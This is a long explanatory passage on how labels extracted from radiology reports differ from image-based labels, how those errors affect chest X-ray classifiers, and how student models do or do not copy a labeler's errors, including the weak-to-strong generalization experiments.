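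The instruction can explain at most 65 of the 223 missed central chests, although they suspected it there too. It applies to the central chest only when the report is positive for an enlarged heart, which was true of no more than 50 reports where the image also showed an enlarged heart and 15 where it did not. The other 158 or more must have another cause, probably that the report never mentioned the central chest.

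Radiologists also leave out findings that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the X-ray. In intensive care, they often mention an enlarged heart only when something has changed. One report in the study describes a shadow at the base of the left lung but doesn't mention the heart, which the image readers marked as enlarged.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* found the same pattern in 1,000 studies, for which one group of radiologists labeled the images and another labeled the reports. The image group marked 121 enlarged hearts and the report group marked 37, but only about 13 were marked by both. For medical devices and other foreign objects, the counts were 186 and 81, and the image group also marked nearly all of the 81. The paper attributes the overwhelming majority of disagreements to findings that called for no action, such as devices already in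 place, signs of aging in the spine, and anything unchanged since the last X-ray.

Knowledge of earlier X-rays instead adds positives to the report labels. Jain and colleagues found that it contributed to the 65 extra effusions and 49 extra cases of edema. A radiologist who saw a large effusion last week may write "decreased" or "trace residual" today, and the report label is then positive. Someone who sees only today's image may find too little fluid to call it an effusion.

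A label also depends on which section of the report it comes from. In a typical report, the Findings section describes what the radiologist saw and the Impression summarizes what it means. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the Findings mention an enlarged heart but the Impression does not, so the report label is no. Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had radiologists label the two sections of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately. Agreement between the sections was low, with an average kappa of 0.31 across four findings. The radiologists marked an enlarged heart as present in 188 Findings sections and 101 Impressions.

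A careful second reader who followed the same instructions would give the same labels, so none of these differences is a slip in the sense used earlier. Someone who knows the practice can also predict many of the errors. For example, the lung opacity label will probably be wrong when edema is present, and the heart label will probably be wrong when the patient has been in intensive care for a week with nothing new to report. Some circumstances that predict an error are visible in the image, but how a radiologist divides a report into sections usually is not.

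Jain and colleagues also found ordinary mistakes and borderline cases. In one case, the radiologist didn't report an effusion that a reviewer could see. In another, the radiologist reported a "possible small" effusion that the reviewer considered borderline.

### Where slips dominate

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found many more errors in reading the text. Two radiologists checked the public labels on 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR. On the CheXpert images, each accepted only about half of the labels. At least one of them rejected the label on 70 images, and for 64 of those the original report supported the radiologist's correction, so the error occurred when the label was extracted from the report.

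The difference from Jain and colleagues' result probably comes from how the researchers chose the images. In each set of 120, they picked 100 because they were labeled positive for a particular disease. This kind of sample reveals false positives well, such as a negated pneumonia recorded as pneumonia, but it reveals few omissions, because a disease that the report never mentioned doesn't get a positive label. Jain and colleagues compared labels on all 500 studies, whatever the reports said, so they could count omissions as well. An audit that samples only positive labels could therefore make it seem that a better text reader would fix most of the problem.

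Errors in reading reports can vary with patient characteristics. Santomartino and colleagues (2024) found that automated report labelers were less accurate for patients over 80. Signs of age, such as wear in the spine, are visible on a chest X-ray, so an image model might be able to predict which X-rays are more likely to be mislabeled.

### Consistent readers, different labels

Two people who read the same reports may agree almost perfectly and still give labels that don't match the images. Fytas and colleagues tested this with 650 studies from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two radiologists labeled each image without the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labeled the reports without seeing the images.

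The table gives weighted kappa for each comparison, which counts a disagreement between yes and no as worse than one between yes and uncertain. The last column compares the settled image labels with each reader's report labels.

| Finding | Between two image readers | Between two report readers | Between image and report labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
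| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 to 0.56 |

For consolidation, the report readers agreed with each other at 0.94, but their labels matched the image labels at only about 0.22. The 0.94 measures reproducibility, which is whether another reader of the same text would give the same label. It does not measure validity, which is whether the label records the intended target. If the target is what the image shows, the 0.22 indicates that the labels have low validity.

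The direction of the errors also differs by finding. Of the atelectasis in the image labels, 75% was missing from the reports. For consolidation, 63% of the positive report labels were not positive on the image. The report readers marked consolidation in about 150 studies, compared with 106 in the settled image labels. The *Caveats* study also found more consolidation in the reports (257) than on the images (143). Fytas and colleagues explain that telling consolidation from other opacities often requires knowing the likely cause, such as an infection. The radiologist who writes the report may know that the patient has a fever, while someone with only the image often chooses the broader label "lung opacity".

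If a dataset builder checks report labels by having a second person read the same reports, the labels will look accurate, but the check provides little evidence of whether they match the images.

### Image labels have errors too

This explanation is also a reason to doubt that the image label is the truth. If the patient does have an infection filling the air spaces, the report is right, and the image reader lacked the information to recognize it. The same could be true of the small effusions that only the reporting radiologist could trace from earlier X-rays.

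Image readers also disagree with one another, sometimes more than the two sources do. On atelectasis, the Cambridge readers had a kappa of 0.15, with one marking 44 cases and the other 165. The settled labels have the same numbers of yes, uncertain and no as the second reader's, which suggests that the senior radiologist sided with that reader throughout. Much of the atelectasis that seems to be missing from the reports could therefore reflect one person's threshold for marking it. A majority vote of five readers, as in Jain and colleagues' study, depends less on any one reader, but all five still lack the patient's history.

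Enlarged hearts show the same problem. One Cambridge reader marked 153 and the other 21 in the same 650 images. In the MIMIC-CXR sample, the Findings sections were positive for an enlarged heart in 188 of 735 studies, but the two image readers marked only 27 and 9. Jain and colleagues found the reverse, with image readers marking far more enlarged hearts than the report reader. We therefore can't assume that report labels always undercount enlarged hearts. Whether they do depends on the hospital, the section of the report and how the image readers judge a borderline heart.

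Fytas and colleagues conclude that neither source is better for every purpose. Image labels suit a test of what someone can see in the X-ray alone, and report labels suit a test of agreement with a radiologist who knows the patient. The two report readers differed from the image labels to almost the same degree on every finding, which suggests a stable difference between reading an image and reading a report rather than random error.

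### The reference labels can change the winner

The choice of target can also determine which model a hospital would buy. Fytas and colleagues ranked a large group of chest X-ray models by their AUROC against the image labels and against each reader's report labels.

For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on both sets of report labels ranked ninth on the image labels, and the top model on the image labels ranked fourth on the report labels. For consolidation, the top model on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. Rankings hardly changed for pleural effusion, where the two sources agree most.

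Weak models generally stayed weak under either set of reference labels. For atelectasis, the correlation between the two rankings of all models was at least 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. But among models trained first on paired images and reports and then on labeled X-rays, the correlation was about 0.21. This group included several of the strongest models, and their scores were close enough that changing the labels could easily reorder them.

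For consolidation, the models also averaged a higher AUROC against the image labels (0.77) than against the report labels (0.71), even though most had trained on labels taken from reports. One likely reason is that some report labels depend on the patient's history, which a model cannot get from the image.

### What language models can and cannot fix

Language models can avoid many of the errors that fixed rules cause. They can recognize a misspelled diagnosis or an unusual way of writing "no fracture" without anyone adding a phrase to a list. They can also apply finer categories, such as "Stable" in Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' labeler.

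In Li and colleagues' comparison with measured heart sizes, the language model missed about a quarter fewer enlarged hearts than CheXpert did.

Some of the remaining errors depend on the labeler's inputs and instructions. A language model can read the Findings as well as the Impression, and it can mark lung opacity whenever it marks edema. If it also has the patient's earlier reports, it may be able to tell whether a heart described as "unchanged" was already enlarged. A rule-based program could make some of these corrections too.

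A labeler cannot extract a finding that the report omits, and such omissions caused nearly all the missed enlarged hearts that Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues traced. The Cambridge results show the same limit. The radiologists who read the reports there agreed with each other almost perfectly on consolidation, but their labels still differed from the image labels, and a language model that read the text as well as they did would differ about as much. Fytas and colleagues call for studies of labels extracted by language models, but note that even with better extraction, developers would still have to specify which target they want.

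A labeler can be designed to infer what the report omits. Jain and colleagues found that a report positive for edema roughly doubled the odds of an enlarged central chest on the image, probably because heart failure can cause both. Using such relationships to predict image labels from CheXpert's outputs raised the F1 for an enlarged central chest from 0.20 to 0.67. But 253 of the 500 images showed an enlarged central chest, so labeling every image positive would also score 0.67. Their VisualCheXbert labeler, which learns to predict an image model's output from the full text of the report, reached 0.73.

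These guesses can be right more often than labels that treat a blank as "no", but they rely on what is typical of patients with similar reports. If two reports are worded identically and don't mention the heart, the labeler must give both patients the same label, even if only one has an enlarged heart.

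## What image models learn from report labels

The direct way to measure how report labels affect an image model is to train the same network on the same X-rays several times, changing only the labels. Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) did this with the CheXpert collection in *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models*. They made five sets of labels for the training X-rays. Two came from the CheXpert program, one counting "uncertain" as no and the other as yes. Two came from CheXbert in the same way, and one from VisualCheXbert. They trained a DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image network, on each set, then tested all five models on the 500 studies that radiologists had labeled from the images.

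The table gives each model's AUROC. The weighted average gives more weight to findings with more positive cases.

| Finding | CheXpert, uncertain = no | CheXpert, uncertain = yes | CheXbert, uncertain = no | CheXbert, uncertain = yes | VisualCheXbert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged central chest | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Atelectasis | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
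| Edema | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lung opacity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Support devices | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| No finding | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Weighted average | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

VisualCheXbert's labels produced the best model overall, but nearly all of its lead over CheXpert comes from two findings, the enlarged central chest and atelectasis. Across the other six findings, the plain average is 0.89 with VisualCheXbert's labels and 0.88 with CheXpert's, however the researchers counted "uncertain" labels.

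Labels that matched the radiologists better did not always produce a better model. Counting "uncertain" as yes raised the weighted F1 of CheXpert's labels from 0.50 to 0.55, but the AUROC of the model trained on them fell from 0.83 to 0.76. For the label "enlarged central chest", F1 rose from 0.10 to 0.20 while AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.30.

### A model worse than guessing

With an AUROC of 0.30, the model ranked normal central chests above enlarged ones in 70% of pairs. The 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.35, so an unlucky choice of test studies can't explain this. Reversing the model's scores would give an AUROC of 0.70, about the same as the model trained with "uncertain" counted as no. The model had therefore learned some visible property related to the size of the central chest, but used it to give normal chests higher scores than enlarged ones.

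Random errors cannot do this to a well-trained model as long as J is above zero, because they leave the examples in the same order. If J is very small, a network trained on too little data might fail to distinguish enlarged from normal, but its AUROC should then be around 0.5.

The real labels had a very small J, about 0.01. The counts in VisualCheXbert (Jain et al.) imply that a radiologist reading the reports marked enlargement of the central chest as positive or uncertain in 30 of the 253 studies where the image showed it, and in 26 of the 247 where it did not. Uncertain labels alone were slightly more common in the studies without enlargement (21) than in those with it (17). The CheXpert training set has 9,020 studies labeled positive for this category and 10,148 labeled uncertain (Irvin et al.). If uncertain labels are treated as positive, more than half of the positive examples come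 from hedged or ambiguous sentences.

### How a reporting habit could reverse a label

The likely cause is that radiologists tend to name only the most specific finding. When a radiologist reports an obviously enlarged heart without mentioning the central chest separately, the labeler marks the central chest as not enlarged, even though it is. Radiologists would then comment on the central chest more often in other cases, such as when the patient was rotated and the outline is hard to judge.

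The following numbers are invented, but the overall rates are close to the measured ones.

| X-rays | Number | Recorded as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Central chest enlarged, heart obviously large | 350 | 4% |
| Central chest enlarged for another reason | 150 | 30% |
| Central chest normal | 500 | 10% |

Overall, the labeler outputs yes for 11.8% of enlarged central chests and 10% of normal ones, so J is slightly above zero. But a perfect learner can distinguish the 350 enlarged cases with large hearts, and it scores them 0.04, below the 0.10 it gives normal X-rays. Only the remaining 150 enlarged cases score above the normal ones, so its AUROC is 0.30. An overall J above zero therefore ensures a correct ranking only if the errors are random.

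The VisualCheXbert paper supports one part of this explanation. It found that the odds of an enlarged central chest on the image were 9.6 times as high when the report was positive for an enlarged heart. A labeler that leaves the central chest label blank for those reports marks many of the clearest cases as negative.

The habit can't be the whole cause, because the model trained with "uncertain" counted as no had the same omissions in its labels and still reached 0.69. The uncertain mentions must have reversed the ranking, which would happen if they were rarer on X-rays with obviously large hearts. Jain and colleagues do not test this or explain the 0.30. A simple test would be to change the central chest label to yes wherever the heart label is yes, then retrain. If the AUROC rose well above 0.5, the omissions would be the probable cause.

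### Other explanations for the 0.30

The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, could have contributed. Irvin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 4,800 batches and kept those with the best average AUROC on five findings, which did not include enlarged central chest. Jain and colleagues followed the same training procedure and kept the checkpoint that did best on the validation set. If Jain and colleagues judged checkpoints by the same five findings, they could have kept one that happened to rank images poorly for enlarged central chest.

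A bad checkpoint is less likely to be the only cause, because CheXbert's labels showed a similar pattern. Counting its uncertain labels as yes lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.55. CheXbert's labels aren't independent of CheXpert's, but the network trained on CheXbert's labels had its own training run and checkpoints.

Alternatively, the labels may have contained too little information to determine the ranking. If a model gives nearly the same score to every X-ray, tiny accidental differences decide the order. If these differences happen to follow a visible property such as heart size, the AUROC can be far above or below 0.5. Training the network several times from different random starting points would help test this explanation, since an accidental ranking should not recur, but the paper reports only one model for each set of labels.

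AUROCs below 0.5 also occur in models that never trained on labels for the finding. Fytas and colleagues tested models that score an X-ray by how closely it matches a phrase such as "persistent atelectasis". Several scored below 0.5 for atelectasis and consolidation. These models had learned from pairs of images and reports, so reporting habits may have affected them too. But an AUROC below 0.5 alone doesn't prove that a model was trained on reversed labels.

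### Findings where the labeler hardly mattered

For edema and pleural effusion, AUROC stayed within three points across all five sets of labels. The next table compares findings by the number of uncertain studies per 100 positive ones in CheXpert's training set, and by J for a radiologist's report labels on the 500 test studies, calculated as if every uncertain label were correct.

| Finding | Uncertain per 100 positive | J, at best | Range of AUROC |
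|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged central chest | 113 | 0.10 | 0.30 to 0.85 |
| Atelectasis | 100 | 0.42 | 0.70 to 0.84 |
| Enlarged heart | 29 | 0.29 | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Edema | 24 | 0.55 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | 12 | 0.73 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Lung opacity | 5 | 0.41 | 0.89 to 0.92 |
| Support devices | 1 | 0.74 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

The findings with the most uncertain labels varied the most, partly because two pairs of label sets differ only in how they count "uncertain", a choice that affects few effusion studies. J predicts this variation less well. Lung opacity has a slightly lower J than atelectasis, yet every model scored at least 0.89 on it.

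The kind of error probably matters too. Many of the extra effusions and cases of edema in the reports were small remnants of something larger on an earlier X-ray. These errors fall on borderline images, so a large effusion still gets more yes labels than a clear chest, which preserves the ranking. The labels for the central chest, by contrast, miss obvious cases. Effusion is also easy to recognize without the patient's history, which Fytas and colleagues give as the reason its labels were the most consistent in their study.

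*Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) found a similar lack of effect in X-rays of the arm. The researchers trained networks on labels that GPT-4o extracted from reports, and 98.6% of the labels in the test sets were correct. On elbow X-rays from outside the training data, AUROC was 0.79 whichever way they counted uncertain findings. The intervals were wide (0.61 to 0.87 for one version), so this test could have missed a moderate difference, but not a drop to 0.30.

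### How VisualCheXbert makes its labels

VisualCheXbert reads a report and predicts what radiologists would see on the X-ray. Jain and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained an image network on CheXpert's X-rays and report labels.
2. They ran that network on the MIMIC-CXR X-rays, from a different hospital, and recorded its probability for each of the 14 categories.
3. They trained BERT, a language model, to predict those probabilities from the Impression section of each report. BERT never saw the images.
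4. For each finding, they fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of BERT's 14 outputs into a yes or no. They fitted it to radiologists' image labels.

The last step was especially important for the enlarged central chest. Applying a cutoff to BERT's output for that category alone gave an F1 of 0.44. The regression raised it to 0.73 because it could also use the outputs for related findings, such as an enlarged heart.

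This step also complicates the comparison of image models, because the researchers fitted the regression on the same 500 studies they later used to test those models. They held out each study in turn when they scored the labeler itself. The overlap gives VisualCheXbert little information, just a handful of weights per finding, and no test image entered the training set. Still, it was the only labeler adjusted to the test radiologists' idea of an enlarged central chest. Part of the improvement from 0.69 to 0.85 may come from that adjustment rather than from the image network in the first two steps. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training another image model on CheXpert's labels after a similar regression.

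### Why a second flawed model can help

The image network used to train BERT was itself trained on flawed report labels. Its outputs can still be more accurate than those labels, because it can't predict all of their errors.

Suppose 100 X-rays show similarly enlarged hearts, but only 60 of the reports mention the enlargement in their Impression sections. If nothing in the images distinguishes those 60 cases from the other 40, the network gives all 100 a probability of about 0.6. BERT then trains on a target of about 0.6 for the 40 reports that don't mention it, instead of the 0 that CheXpert would have assigned.

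BERT can average out some of the image network's mistakes in the same way. If an unusual shadow makes the network miss an effusion and the report doesn't mention the shadow, BERT can't distinguish this report from similar ones where the network was right, so it predicts the average for all of them.

An error survives both steps if the cases where it occurs can be recognized from both the image and the report. For example, breathing tubes are visible on an X-ray, and reports often mention them. If the image network has learned to treat tubes as evidence of a normal heart, BERT can learn to lower the probability of an enlarged heart whenever a report mentions a tube. The next image model, trained on BERT's labels, would then learn the same error.

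This method can also add errors that the original labels did not have. In a separate analysis of a radiologist's report labels, Jain and colleagues found that the odds of a support device on the image were 0.17 times as high when the report was labeled as showing a fracture. They suggest this is because X-rays for fractures usually come from emergency or outpatient departments, where few patients have such devices. A labeler that relies on this pattern will tend to miss support devices in intensive care patients with broken ribs.

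### Training on radiologists' labels

Radiologists can also label X-rays directly, without using the reports. *Detection of Pneumothorax with Deep Learning Models* (Hallinan, Feng and colleagues, 2022) compared such labels with the public ones for ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A program had extracted the public labels from reports, and they included 5,302 cases of pneumothorax. Four radiologists relabeled the images and found 5,138.

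These totals are close, but the labels can still differ on which patients have a pneumothorax. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues ran six labelers on the reports for 24,709 of the relabeled studies, and the best F1 against the radiologists was 0.78.

Hallinan and colleagues trained three kinds of network separately on radiologists' labels and text-derived labels. According to Health Imaging's *Why deep learning trained on radiologist-labeled data may be worth added time*, all three did significantly better on NIH images when trained on the radiologists' labels. The networks trained on text-derived labels did reasonably well on those images, but markedly worse on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore. Since both versions used the same image collection, this is fairly direct evidence that the labels made the difference.

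In *Better performance of deep learning pulmonary nodule detection using chest radiography*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained two models to detect nodules, which are small round spots in the lung. They trained one on NIH X-rays with labels derived from report text and the other on Korean X-rays whose nodules radiologists had confirmed on CT scans. CT is a stricter standard because it can reveal nodules that ribs hide on an X-ray.

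| Test set | Source of test labels | AUROC, text-derived training labels | AUROC, CT-confirmed training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Report text | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Gil Medical Center, Korea | CT scans | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| VinBig, Vietnam | Radiologists reading X-rays | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Each model outperformed the other on the labels most like those it was trained on. A developer who tested only on NIH's labels would have chosen the model that did worse at both outside hospitals. The CT-confirmed training set was smaller, with 4,446 X-rays against 7,218, so the amount of training data does not explain its advantage.

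But the two training sets contained different images as well as different labels. The CT-confirmed model's lead was 17 points on the Korean test set and 5 on the Vietnamese one, so some of it may reflect similar patients or equipment. The text-derived labels also had some value, since training on them first and on the CT-confirmed labels second raised the AUROC on the Vietnamese images from 0.78 to 0.83, though it made no difference at the Korean hospital.

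### Random flips in chest X-ray data

In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used chest X-rays from a CT-confirmed dataset from two Korean hospitals and equally large samples from NIH and CheXpert. They reduced every label to "normal" or "abnormal", then randomly flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels.

In the CT-confirmed data, flipping 2% of the labels lowered the AUROC by 0.097, and flipping 16% lowered it by 0.197. In the public datasets, the AUROC did not drop significantly until 32% of the labels were flipped. Jang and colleagues concluded that image networks are very sensitive to wrong labels, and that the public datasets seemed robust only because their labels were already so poor.

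The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with the theory of random errors. Flipping 2% of labels leaves J at 0.96. By the usual rule of thumb, that should do about as much harm as losing 8% of the training images, which would rarely reduce AUROC by a tenth. Flipping 32% of labels also did slightly less harm than flipping 16%. Jang and colleagues trained for only 20 passes through the data and acknowledge that repeated training runs are needed, so differences between runs may account for much of the drop. Their significance tests also look unreliable. For CheXpert, they report a drop of 0.048 as insignificant (p = 0.86) and a smaller drop of 0.028 as highly significant.

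Their explanation for the public datasets is more plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The test sets for NIH and CheXpert kept their text-derived labels, so the main results measure how well each model predicted the labeler's output. The researchers also suspect that the public data contain errors that depend on the patient's history, such as a "no finding" label for a report of "no interval change", and random flips do not reproduce these errors.

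### Retraining with newer labelers

Developers still train on report labels, though they increasingly test on radiologists' readings of the images. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), teams trained models on 142,928 X-rays with labels extracted from Spanish reports, and the organizers tested the models on images that radiologists had annotated.

Language models now make it easy to relabel such collections. *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports. Its labels agreed well with the existing ones overall (kappa 0.884) but poorly on enlarged lymph nodes (0.309). When radiologists checked 99 of the lymph node disagreements against the report text, they sided with GPT-5.4 on 91. The paper leaves the effect on trained models to future work. *Med-AR* (2026)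 reports an average kappa of about 0.83 between seven language models labeling the same X-ray reports. It treats the labels as weak supervision because nobody had checked them against the images.

Studies that retrained image models found modest gains. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR with labels from their language model and from three older labelers, then tested them only against radiologists' image labels. The language model's labels raised AUROC by 1.1 points over the best alternative. Better reading of the text accounts for only part of that gain, because the researchers also replaced yes-or-no labels with probabilities, taught the classifier where each finding was, and left out findings that a report described only as stable.

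*GreenRFM* (2026) reports a similar comparison for Merlin, a collection of CT scans. Training on labels from the language model Doubao gave an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.858 for the official labels with uncertain cases excluded and 0.844 with those cases counted as negative. The two sets of labels agreed almost perfectly with uncertain cases excluded (kappa 0.94), but kappa fell to 0.43 with them counted as negative. Much of the gain may therefore come from differences in labeling scans whose reports give no definite answer.

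## When a student model copies its labeler and when it does not

A student is a model trained on another model's labels. A perfect student with unlimited data copies every labeler error that it can predict from the examples. Real students have limited data, and many have learned something about the task before they train on the labels, so they can miss error patterns that their features would allow them to learn. Some students become more accurate than their labeler.

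Some imitable errors (those that a student can predict from its features) are much easier to copy than others. If a student already has a feature for breathing tubes, it can copy an error that occurs on X-rays with tubes by changing one weight. If the error depends on a complicated combination of features, the student may need many thousands of examples to learn it, so it is more likely to do so when it trains longer on new examples.

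Prior knowledge can keep a student from copying its labeler's errors. A language model that has read millions of product reviews probably has a feature that tracks whether a review is favorable. Training on mostly correct labels will quickly connect this feature to the answer, before the student has learned the labeler's pattern of errors. Researchers call a concept salient when a model already represents it this clearly.

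### Small models that label data for large ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small language models label data for large ones. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the small model as a stand-in for the human. Each experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels (that is, train an existing model further on one task), then have it label new examples.
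2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how far the student gets from the labeler's score toward the ceiling:

PGR = (student − labeler) / (ceiling − labeler)

If the labeler is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all of the labeler's answers would have a PGR of zero.

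The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak labelers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labelers, but sometimes above 40% when labeler and student were close in size |
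| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred (reward modeling) | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their labelers in nearly every setting, although they were trained only to match the labels. But results were weakest in reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues list the reason for this difference as an open question.

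In chess, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. The researchers improved the results by training two models of intermediate size in sequence. Each trained on the previous model's labels and then relabeled the data for the next model. This helped only slightly on the language questions and not at all in reward modeling.

The language results could partly depend on the students' earlier training data. GPT-4 models train on text written by people, which probably includes questions and answers much like those in the tests. To check whether the results required such exposure, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images. They used AlexNet, an older image network, to label photographs for students whose features came from DINO, a method that learns from images without any labels. AlexNet labeled 56.6% of the photographs correctly.

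| Student's features | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 network | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 network | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a student can improve on its labeler without having seen human answers to similar questions. The table also shows a weakness of PGR. The student with the better features was more accurate but had a lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher.

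### Copying before the first pass is over

In these experiments, when the labeler was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose at first, then fell well before the student had seen every training example once. Overfitting usually means that a model starts to memorize examples it has seen many times. These students had not yet seen any example twice, so they were probably overfitting by learning patterns in the labeler's errors that also applied to new examples.

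Burns and colleagues measured the damage by stopping each student's training when it was most accurate. This raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language questions. But finding that point required correct labels, which a developer who relies on an automated labeler may not have. Stopping when the student best matched the labeler on held-out examples was 10 points worse on the language questions than stopping when the student was most accurate.

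The students' answers also showed copying. Students often agreed with the labeler on more questions than the labeler got right. For example, if a labeler is right on 60 of 100 questions and the student agrees with it on 75, at most 60 of those shared answers can be correct, so at least 15 must be wrong.

Larger students shared fewer of the labeler's errors than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited. Another explanation is that larger models are better at the tasks. On a yes-or-no question that the labeler got wrong, any student that disagrees with the labeler is right, so a more capable student would share fewer errors even if it copied just as much.

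### Rewarding a student for its own answers

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the label disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss against the labeler's label) + α × (loss against the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

The number α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 but the label is "no". Ordinary training pushes the probability toward zero. With α at 0.75, the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.75, so the probability barely changes and the student still answers "yes".

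This confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest labeler. It worked largely by making students copy fewer of the labeler's errors. With this loss, stopping training at the best moment added only about 5 points to PGR instead of 15. In a few settings, the student's answers matched the correct labels more often than the labels it had trained on.

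The confidence loss helped most when the student was much larger than its labeler. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, ran similar experiments and found that students beat their labelers on all but four datasets, where all the models were already nearly perfect. The confidence loss had little effect at the model sizes EleutherAI used.

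The added term reinforces the student's existing answer, whether that answer is right or wrong, so it helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with the labeler. That is plausible for a large language model answering questions about everyday facts, but an image network that learns about enlarged hearts only from report labels has little independent knowledge to reinforce.

### Making the intended concept more salient

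The largest students could already do many of the language tasks with little training. With five solved examples in the prompt, they were often about as accurate as they were after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they mainly needed the faulty labels to indicate which task the researchers wanted.

For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues tried to make the concept more salient to the student before training it on labels. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and the competing answers, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, it brought PGR to about 30–40%.

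Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have helped the student recognize good answers. But the result supports the idea that a student copies its labeler less when it already knows the subject well.

### Same accuracy, different errors

In those experiments, the labeler's errors were mistakes a small language model happened to make, but in an appendix, Burns and colleagues chose the errors deliberately.

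In the first experiment, researchers ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a medium-sized language model and recorded its features. The labeler was a linear classifier that used only some of these features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could copy the labeler exactly, including its errors, by ignoring the extra features.

The labelers were trained on 10,000 questions with correct answers, and the students on another 13,000 with the labelers' answers. The students were barely more accurate than their labelers, and agreed with them far more often than the labelers were right.

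The researchers then replaced the labeler's errors with random ones by flipping correct labels until their accuracy matched the labeler's. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

Another version combined systematic and random errors. The researchers took a labeler that used 300 features and randomly flipped some of its answers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the labeler had before the flips, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

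Further tests used fine-tuned language models. The researchers began with correct labels for each dataset and flipped as many as a small model would have gotten wrong, choosing the questions in several ways:

- at random
- the longest questions, or the shortest
- the questions on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the questions on which the ceiling model was most confidently right

Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. When the wrong labels fell on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes. A student needs only a rough measure of length to predict these errors. When the wrong labels were random flips, students often kept improving throughout training.

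In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every prompt with a sentence stating whether the labeler had marked the answer as correct, followed by "What do you think?" The student could then match the labels just by repeating that sentence.

| Average PGR | Ordinary training | With the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | About 0.2 | About 0.8 |
| Labeler's answer added to the question | 0.002 | 0.046 |

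The added sentence did not change what the student knew about the tasks, but the student's advantage over the labeler almost disappeared. So even when a concept is salient to a student, the student will still copy its labeler if copying is easy enough. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect was small and varied a lot.

Real labeling errors are rarely this predictable from the input. A breathing tube on an X-ray might make a missed finding more likely, but it does not reveal the label. Most real errors are probably more predictable than random flips but less predictable than errors in a test where the answer is printed in the question. These tests do not show how quickly copying increases between those two extremes.

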